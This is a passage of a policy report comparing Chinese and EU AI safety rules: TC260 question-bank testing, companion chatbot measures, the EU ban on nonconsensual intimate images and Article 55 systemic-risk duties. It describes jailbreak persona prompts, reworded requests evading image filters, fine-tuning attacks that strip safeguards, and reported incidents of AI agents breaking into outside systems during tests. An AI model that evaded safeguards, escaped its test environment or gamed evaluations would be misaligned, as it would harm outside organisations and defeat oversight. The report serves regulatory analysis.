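Under TC260-003, the provider may run the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it runs the assessment itself, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the overall assessment and its legal part must sign the report. The provider marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. A provider that has missed a requirement may say so, explain how it plans to meet it and file the report with the conclusion that the requirements are "partially met". TC260-003 does not state whether the regulator must then reject the filing. The 2025 standard omits the signature requirement and describes methods that a provider, a third-party evaluator or an oversight department could apply.

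Each provider writes its own question bank, so it knows the questions its model will be tested on. The 2025 standard suggests that a provider build a bank of questions that cause risky output, use it to "optimize the model", and then test again. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but reusing the same questions in the final assessment makes the result unreliable, because a model that has learned the right answers to 2,000 questions may do worse on 2,000 new ones. The standard does not require the provider to keep the two sets apart.

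Public question sets have the same weakness, because any developer can train on them. Most of the questions Cui and colleagues used came from one such set, which Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both drafters of the standard, had published online. The score also depends on how the prompts are worded. When the researchers added instructions to adopt a dangerous persona and never refuse, average compliance in their test of altered prompts fell from 92.8% to 76%.

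Both documents call for updating the question banks at least monthly and the keyword library, a list of at least 10,000 terms, at least weekly. Neither specifies how many questions must be new. Updating a bank does not require a new assessment, which is due only after an important update to the model. A regulator that wanted a stronger test could keep its own bank, draw the sample itself and discard the questions after use. It would then have to keep paying people to write new questions, and could no longer publish them for outsiders to criticise.

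Marking the answers introduces further error. The standard requires two checks of the general bank, one by people and one by software such as keyword filters or classifiers. Cui and colleagues compared automated judges with the majority vote of three legal experts on 249 answers. A single model without expert feedback agreed with the experts 94.4% of the time, but its reported scores imply that it missed 9 of the 22 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of the 227 acceptable answers. With the same error rates, a model whose true pass rate was 88% would score about 91% and pass. Three automated judges given expert corrections missed only one of the 22 violations.

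The human check catches some of these mistakes, but the experts did not always agree. Their agreement score was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The objection that the test measures political obedience

Much of what the standard counts as unsafe is political speech. The listed risks include harming the national image and undermining national unity, which could cover ordinary criticism of the government. CSET points out that the rules on questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's tightly censored internet. The bank of answerable questions does little to protect criticism of the government, because a model is not allowed to refuse to discuss the political system, but its answers must still avoid the listed risks.

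The emphasis affects which harms the test covers. The bank of questions the model should refuse need only cover the first two groups of risks, so a provider could fill it without one question about suicide. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it required no test for any of them, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. The standard's numerical thresholds are based on counts of unacceptable answers, not on what a model can do, so *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is generous in taking them as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards".

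Cui and colleagues found that Chinese models complied more often than foreign ones in all six categories of question. The gap was widest on socialist core values and on China's constitution, and narrower on commercial violations, which is some evidence of how much the political content matters. Even so, 5 of the 11 non-Chinese models met the compliance threshold, including models from the Claude and GPT series.

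The objection is a good reason not to treat a Chinese pass as proof of safety as an EU or Californian regulator would understand it, but it is weaker against the test method. Another government could keep the paired refusal thresholds and replace the list of risks. It would still need categories that markers can agree on, and they are unlikely to agree on what counts as "harming the national image".

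### Companion services since July 2026

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, add rules for companion chatbots. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's article-by-article account, lists no pass rate among the duties. Providers remain subject to the general rules on generative AI.

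Several duties resemble those in California and New York but go further. The service may not generate content that encourages, glorifies or implies self-harm or suicide. If a user shows extreme emotions, it must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the service detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whereas a referral notice is enough under California's SB 243. Providers must also display a reminder every two hours of continuous use.

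The strictest rules protect minors. Providers may not offer a virtual partner or family member to anyone under 18, and a child under 14 needs a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service. Providers must identify minors and put them into a separate mode with time limits and parental controls. They also may not cater excessively to users of any age or make them emotionally dependent. An inspector can use a child's account to check whether a service offers a virtual partner, but the rules include no measure of excessive catering.

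Compliance depends on a safety assessment, which the provider must send to the provincial internet regulator before launch, after significant technical changes, and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must explain, among other things, how the service identifies users in extreme situations and what it does about them. The regulator reviews the assessment reports in writing each year and may inspect the premises of a provider that failed to do an assessment. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing before listing it. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine for a violation that endangers life or health and causes harm is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), roughly equal to two days of New York's maximum daily penalty.

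Large providers responded by removing features. ByteDance scheduled custom personas on Doubao, China's most popular chatbot with over 300 million monthly users, to shut down on the day the rules took effect, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Alibaba planned to shut down the human-like agents on its Qwen service on 10 July and related features on 15 July. Tencent had already removed the equivalent feature from Yuanbao in June. ByteDance let users export their conversations and said it would delete the data on 15 October. Some users objected to losing long-time companions, as Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*.

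The rules were probably not the only reason. Doubao attributed the change to "product adjustment" in its notice, and an industry observer told Ma and Zhang that the companies might also be cutting investment in features that made little money. Still, three competitors withdrew similar products within weeks of the deadline. Users could create almost any character, so each provider would have had to recognise minors, romantic role-play and signs of dependence across personas it had not designed. Newsom had warned that AB 1064 might amount to a ban for minors. In China, adults lost these features too, although the rules allow companion services for adults.

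## The EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent

In late December 2025 the social network X added picture editing to its chatbot Grok. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that users then made and shared on the platform without consent. Authorities almost immediately began investigating X under the EU's existing laws on online platforms (the Digital Services Act) and data protection (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR). The European Parliament and the member states' governments also agreed on a new ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban sets no pass rate, unlike the Chinese standard. Whether a general image tool breaks the ban depends on what users can get the tool to produce and how good the provider's safeguards are.

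### What the older laws missed

The Digital Services Act applies to a deepfake only once someone shares it on a platform. Platforms must remove illegal content when they become aware of it, and the largest must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including before they launch a new feature. The Act covered Grok because users made and posted the pictures on the same platform, but it does not cover a stand-alone app that makes the person in a photograph appear naked and saves the result to the user's phone. From 2027, an EU directive on violence against women will make it a crime throughout the Union to produce such a picture and make it public, but someone who keeps the picture private would not commit that offence.

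In February 2026, 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement about image generation built into social media, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*. The authorities reminded developers of their obligations, but their statement didn't create a duty to build safeguards into the generator.

The new duty is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is mainly intended to simplify the EU's AI Act and postpone parts of it. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi complained that lawmakers had rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. The haste may explain why so much of the ban's meaning is in Recital 12, an explanatory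 paragraph of roughly 900 words in the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital cannot override the articles.

### Who can break the ban

The regulation adds two practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the uses of AI the EU prohibits. One concerns realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material, which EU criminal law already defines.

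A provider can break the ban in two ways. It may offer a system whose intended purpose is to generate such material. Or it may offer a system for other purposes that meets all of these conditions:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features.
- Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
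- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safety measures to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

The ban does not cover an AI system merely because it can generate intimate images without consent, as the Irish law firm William Fry notes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). "This is not a strict prohibition," Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (2026).

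A deployer, the AI Act's term for an organisation or professional using an AI system, breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A deployer does not break it by generating such material accidentally or by using a badly protected tool lawfully. The Act exempts purely personal use from deployers' duties, so a teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would probably be dealt with by the criminal courts.

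The ban defines intimate material narrowly. Recital 12 lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and it excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that show none of these. Soares mentions AI images of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, in lingerie. A tool that makes such pictures does not break the ban unless they expose a listed body part or show sexually explicit activity. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, gave Soares the example of AI pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which the women may experience as a serious violation. The ban does not cover those pictures, and it also excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies.

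This narrow scope excludes a good deal of abuse, but it makes outputs easier to assess, because two inspectors are more likely to agree on whether a picture shows a listed body part than on whether it humiliates someone.

### Consent

The main question for a system intended to make sexual pictures of real adults is whether the people depicted have consented. Their consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must relate to the particular generation or manipulation, so a woman who agrees to pose for a photograph has not thereby consented to an edited version of it.

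Under Recital 12, the provider of such a system should have a reliable way to collect this consent and demonstrate it. An "I have permission" checkbox would be unlikely to qualify, because it records the user's claim and not the consent of the person in the picture. The provider could get stronger evidence by contacting that person and comparing the photograph with a live image of their face. However, it would then hold facial data linked to sexual pictures, which would be a serious risk in a data breach.

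Semenzin argued to Soares that whoever makes or shares a picture should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they didn't consent. The recital is a step towards this for providers of systems intended for such material, but it doesn't settle who must prove what when a victim confronts the user who made the picture.

Consent is no defence for child sexual abuse material. For providers of general image tools, the simplest course is to block all requests to undress a realistic person. That would also block some legitimate uses that the recital expressly protects, such as virtual clothing trials and medical simulations. Unlike China's standard, the EU ban sets no limit on false refusals, so a provider worried about fines has reason to block too much.

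### Foreseeable and reproducible

After the Grok episode, the provider of a tool that edits photographs of people could not credibly claim that it never expected users to undress them. Foreseeability is more debatable for other products. The ban also covers audio, and the provider of an audiobook voice generator might dispute that it should have expected users to make sexual recordings in a real person's voice.

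"Reproducible" appears to exclude a result that nobody can obtain again, but the regulation does not set a success rate or a number of attempts. Suppose a reworded request gets past the safeguards once in 1,000 attempts on average. A script that sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An authority could call this reproducible because anyone with the script can repeat it, while the provider could argue that it isn't because 99.9% of attempts fail. An inspector would have a stronger case if she recorded the request, the source picture, the settings and the product version, and a colleague then obtained similar results at a similar rate.

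The limit on technical modification matters most for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Rewording a request is not a technical modification, and retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures is surely a significant one. Small add-on files trained by someone else are harder to classify, because a user can load one in a minute but it may change the model's output a great deal. The regulation does not specify whether "significant" refers to the size of the change or the difficulty of making it, and the lawfulness of many open image models could depend on which reading applies.

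### Reasonable and adequate

According to Recital 12, a measure must be reasonable for the specific system, taking into account how the provider releases it. For example, a company that runs an image editor on its own website can monitor for abuse, close accounts and tighten a filter the same day. If a developer has published its model for download, it can improve the next version but cannot recall existing copies.

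In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before lawmakers settled the final text, the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned about the ban's effect on open-source AI. It proposed limiting the ban to systems whose providers neither implement adequate safeguards nor take corrective action after misuse. The final text is stricter, at least on its most natural reading, because it requires measures both to prevent the material and to correct misuse. A provider that releases an unprotected tool would therefore break the ban even if it promptly dealt with every complaint.

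Recital 12 treats preventive measures as adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material in each specific case. The provider must account for misuse that it knows of or could reasonably foresee, including attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

A provider could meet one condition and fail the other. If the best available filters still let through one in five requests for such images, a company that installed them would match the state of the art but would have trouble showing that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood of generating them. The state of the art also changes, so safeguards that were adequate at launch may be inadequate two years later if they are left unchanged. "Demonstrably" means in practice that the provider needs test results, since a description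 of the filter will not show what it catches.

The recital gives examples of possible measures:

- data cleaning
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and output controls
- guardrails that screen prompts while the system runs
- content classifiers and filters
- usage restrictions
- detection of abuse
- procedures for reporting and acting on abusive content

All eight measures act on the system or its use, so a company cannot meet this duty with a risk committee and a whistleblower hotline. Measures "could include" these items, so a provider does not have to adopt any particular one, and adopting all eight may not be enough. William Fry infers that a provider relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to show that its measures are adequate.

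### An outcome with a defence attached

For general image tools, the EU combines an outcome standard with a defence based on the provider's efforts. California's vetoed AB 1064 set only an outcome standard, while Adam's Law requires reasonable measures. The EU also requires reasonable measures, but they must be good enough to "reliably prevent" the outcome, so sincere but ineffective efforts will not protect a provider.

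The two parts are hard to reconcile, because if safeguards reliably prevent the material, nobody should be able to reproduce it and the provider should not need a defence. There are two possible interpretations.

Reproducibility could be judged on the underlying system with its safeguards off, or on the product as users receive it. Under the first reading, almost any capable image generator would meet the condition, and the case would depend on the safeguards. Under the second, an inspector who could repeatedly obtain the material would have nearly proved her case, and the defence would mainly help a provider whose up-to-date safeguards had missed one weakness that it quickly corrected. The wording favours the first reading, because it attributes the outcome to the system's design, training and capabilities and adds the lack of safeguards as a further condition. Inspectors following that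 reading would need access to a version without safeguards, or the provider's own records of testing one.

Suppose a social network's image editor starts undressing people in photographs, and after a week of bad press the company announces that it has fixed the problem. An authority recruits adult volunteers who agree to the use of their photographs. Its testers send 200 plainly worded requests to undress them and 200 reworded ones. Two of the plain requests (1%) and 60 of the reworded ones (30%) succeed. The fix works for the requests the newspapers quoted, but users can evade it by changing a few words. The recital requires providers to consider this kind of circumvention, so the safeguards are probably inadequate.

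If the company had instead limited the editor to paying customers, fewer people could have used it and the company could have traced them more easily, but both rates would have stayed the same for subscribers. Even if both announcements were true, an outsider would need the test results to judge how effective the measures were.

The testers also avoid a legal problem, because the volunteers agreed to the specific test and the resulting images are therefore not non-consensual material. The editor never checked whether the volunteers had agreed, so its responses are still good evidence of what it would do with a stranger's photograph.

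### The missing test

No safeguard stops every attempt, and the ban gives providers no way to work out how many failures are too many. Critics can reasonably object that a company faces one of the AI Act's largest fines for missing a standard it cannot calculate in advance.

Recital 12 partly answers this by accepting measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, which allows for some remaining failures. The article uses the stricter phrase "reliably prevent", and a court may have to decide how far the recital softens it. Lawmakers also had some reason to avoid a fixed pass rate, because it would have encouraged developers to train their models to the test, as China's question banks do.

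The objection's point about method is harder to answer. A regulator can keep its test pictures secret and still publish how many attempts it will make, which kinds of circumvention it will try and how it will score the results. Providers could then run a comparable test before launch.

The Commission's guidelines are the obvious place for such a method. The Commission published a draft on 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, The Brussels Times (2026) reported. Providers therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final. The new guidelines will supplement the ones on prohibited AI practices that the Commission issued in February 2025. The earlier guidelines are not binding, and applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, as Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) notes in *Prohibited practices*. The courts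 would therefore still decide how Article 5 applies, even if the final text were precise.

### Who enforces the ban

National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products, are the main enforcers of the ban, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore oversee an image editor built into a large social network, while a national authority would oversee a small nudification app built on someone else's open model.

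If a national authority suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the rules, it can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. For AI systems in very large platforms, review starts with the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires.

The AI Office can get evidence that a journalist with a test account cannot. It can order a company to give it access to the system, explain how the system works and keep data. It can also inspect the company's premises and appoint outside experts. With these powers, officials can check a claimed fix by comparing the filter's settings and logs with their own test results. If the company offers commitments, the office can make them binding and reopen the case over any breach. It must publish its decisions on commitments and violations.

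Many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban when Parliament voted in June 2026, Soares reported. According to The Brussels Times, people and organisations can complain to the relevant authority or go directly to court, and the Commission has set up a complaint tool for systems the AI Office oversees.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage is higher for turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. The AI Office can add daily penalties to make a company comply with its decisions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission would not hesitate to hold providers to account if they did too little, according to a Romanian news report, *Regulamentul UE privind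 inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

Large fines have less effect on an operator that authorities cannot find. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It was too early to judge enforcement, but the law on these sites is comparatively simple. A site that advertises undressing strangers has an obvious purpose, so nobody needs to debate whether its safeguards are adequate. The difficulty is identifying the operator, who may be outside the EU, and getting the site offline.

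The Commission has therefore also approached the companies that lead users to these tools. On the first day of the ban, it sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked what they had done to stop nudification apps from spreading and to keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. An app store can remove an app without knowing who wrote it, although the operator may return under another name.

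### Testing for child abuse material

Using volunteers does not make it legal to test whether an AI system will generate child sexual abuse material. If the system generates a prohibited image, the tester has produced it, which can be a crime even when no real child appears in it. A company that wants to prove its safeguards adequate, or an inspector who doubts them, may risk prosecution by running the most direct test.

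The ban has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, a term from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The directive criminalises certain acts when a person commits them without right, which lets states permit legitimate work such as police investigations. Under Recital 13, such work includes red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban. In *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, also lists authorised testing among the activities the defence can cover.

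However, the exception depends on national law. The regulation lifts its own prohibition where the defence applies, but does not create a defence in countries that lack one. A testing company could therefore be protected in one member state and at risk of prosecution in another. A written authorisation that names the testers, the system and the period, and requires secure deletion of the results, would give staff more certainty than a defence they could raise only after being charged.

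Without such permission, a provider can use indirect tests. It can search its training data for known abuse material and remove it. It can also disconnect the image generator, send prohibited requests to the input filter, and count how many the filter lets through. This tests the filter without producing any images, but it doesn't show what the generator would make from the requests that get through. The provider can test separately whether the model makes explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, so passing tests on known requests would be weak evidence of safety.

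In June 2026 Parliament and the Council also provisionally agreed to revise the criminal law in the 2011 directive to address AI-generated abuse material and systems specifically designed or adapted to produce it. According to INHOPE, they still have to adopt the text formally before member states can begin writing it into national law. The duty to have adequate safeguards already applies in all 27 member states, but the right to test them directly still depends on where the tester works.

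## The EU duty to mitigate systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. This duty is much wider than the ban on intimate images, which covers specific kinds of output. The Act doesn't specify which mitigations to use or how much risk may remain. A voluntary Code of Practice gives examples of mitigations, but leaves each company to propose its own limit on the remaining risk and justify it to the AI Office.

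### Which models and risks Article 55 covers

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. Article 55 covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

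Article 55 gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. This excludes harm that weaker models cause just as easily. A chatbot doesn't need advanced capabilities to encourage a teenager to self-harm, so Article 55 probably doesn't cover that behaviour, although the Code lists public mental health among the subjects a provider should consider.

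The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### From an attack scenario to a limit

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al.) sets out how a company should deal with a systemic risk, from its discovery to the model's release. Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

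The company begins by identifying risks. Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks. To cover cyberattacks, the company writes a scenario in which a criminal gang of modest skill uses the model to break into the software of dozens of hospitals.

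It then analyses the risk by studying records of past attacks, testing the model, working out how the hospital scenario could unfold, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The testers must try at least as hard as the gang would, so they give the model hacking tools and extra computing time. Without safeguards, the model writes a working attack on 20 of 50 test programs (40%).

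Next, the company needs criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A model reaches this company's first tier if it can attack at least 10% of the test programs, and the second if it can take over a simulated corporate network without help. The new model has reached only the first. Under the company's framework (the safety plan that the Code requires it to write), the risk from a first-tier model is acceptable if skilled testers who try to evade the safeguards obtain a working attack in no more than 2% of attempts.

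The company chose the 2% figure itself. The Code requires the company to explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable but gives no number for this or any other risk, so another company could propose 10% and give its own reasons.

The company must also include a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. The Code doesn't set the size of this margin either. This company decides that the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, not just the measured rate, must be below 2%. In the first round, its testers succeed in 4 of 300 attempts, or 1.3%. The upper bound is about 3%, so the model fails. This margin allows only for sampling error. If attackers later invent a better technique, the true rate could be far above 3%, so the company ought to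 add a further allowance.

### What counts as an appropriate mitigation

Having failed its own test, the company must add mitigations. Measure 5.1 of the Code requires them to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and to suit the way the company releases the model. It gives two examples of such pressure: jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards. It also gives eight examples of mitigations:

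- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs or outputs
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests
- staging access, for instance by admitting vetted users first or holding back the downloadable version
- giving other companies tools to mitigate the model's risks
- techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour with high assurance
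- techniques that make groups of AI agents safer, such as identifying each model and monitoring incidents
- other emerging techniques, such as making the model's reasoning easier to inspect or stopping it from subverting its other safeguards

A company may use some or all of these, or something else. The examples differ greatly in maturity. Input and output filters are ordinary products, but nobody can yet give a high-assurance guarantee about the general behaviour of a large language model.

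How robust a mitigation must be depends on what attackers can do to the model. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without its filters and retrain it to stop it refusing requests, so a company that plans to release a model for public download has to show that its safeguards survive retraining. It might rely on having kept dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to release the model.

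Measure 5.1 is part of a broader commitment to keep systemic risk acceptable, so whether a set of mitigations is good enough depends on the company's own criteria. The company in the example adds a second classifier and lets only vetted security professionals ask for working attacks. Its testers, who are not vetted, now succeed once in 300 attempts, so the upper bound falls to about 1.6% and the model passes. With a limit of 10%, the first version would have passed, and the company could have released it without either change.

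### The decision to release and the Model Report

A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take whatever steps are necessary, which can include restricting the release, cancelling it or recalling a model already on sale. It must then mitigate the risks and repeat the whole assessment.

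The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the day of the model's release. No official has to approve the report before the release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it has already sent an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

The Model Report would give an inspector much of what she needs to check the company's reasoning. It must contain:

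- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- a comparison of the risk with mitigations in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each and more if the AI Office asks
- every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are
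- the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation)

The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk.

The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification. If a researcher published a jailbreak that produced a working attack in 20% of attempts, the 1.6% bound would no longer hold and the company would have to assess the risk again. If the company's own change to the model calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The company must separately review its framework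 at least once a year, and the review must list any failures to follow it.

### Safeguard tests and outside evaluators

The Code's appendices require more thorough testing of a mitigation the more the company relies on it. Here the justification for release depends entirely on the safeguards, because the unprotected model wrote attacks on 40% of the test programs. The company must examine whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

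Testers need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. One exemption covers a company that looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in the example would mean a wider margin.

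The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on sale before the Code was published, and the company must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and must have no known difference, for example in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. This spares a company from paying for a full outside evaluation of every smaller version of the same model. However, the benchmarks can be "light-weight", and a low score for hacking ability does not show whether an untested filter has weaknesses.

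After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exemption applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

### What signing the Code changes

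Providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" that they do. The Commission could accept that a company completed every step and still find its mitigations inadequate. A European harmonised standard would give providers more protection, because following one would create a legal presumption of conformity.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories of the Code, according to the news site Arab48. When it came out in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

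A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", for example by submitting its own risk analysis, test results and reasons for thinking its safeguards are sufficient. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, infers from those requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". If so, officials are judging all providers against the Code. A non-signatory could object that the Act obliges it to meet Article 55, not the Code.

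Signing doesn't make a company's framework legally binding. If the company in the example released a model that exceeded its 2% limit, the Commission would still have to establish a breach of Article 55, although exceeding the limit would be strong evidence. California and New York, by contrast, require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents and information, access a model to evaluate it, require corrective or risk-mitigation measures, and impose fines.

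An inquiry would normally start with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can use the provider's ordinary interface or deeper access, such as access to the source code. If it raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to mitigate that risk. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

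The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, less than half the maximum for breaking the ban on intimate images. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding access to the model or giving misleading information, without proving that its safeguards were inadequate.

The AI Office has few people for this work. In the months before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing and opened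 channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data summaries, which fall outside Article 55.

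In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. It had judged that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further request for information reported in November. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on the French technology site KultureGeek.

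Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fine or ordered any provider to restrict a model under Article 55.

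Officials were also preparing rules of procedure. Under a draft described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The draft would let companies see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the agent incidents, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepted that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official argued that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack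 on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

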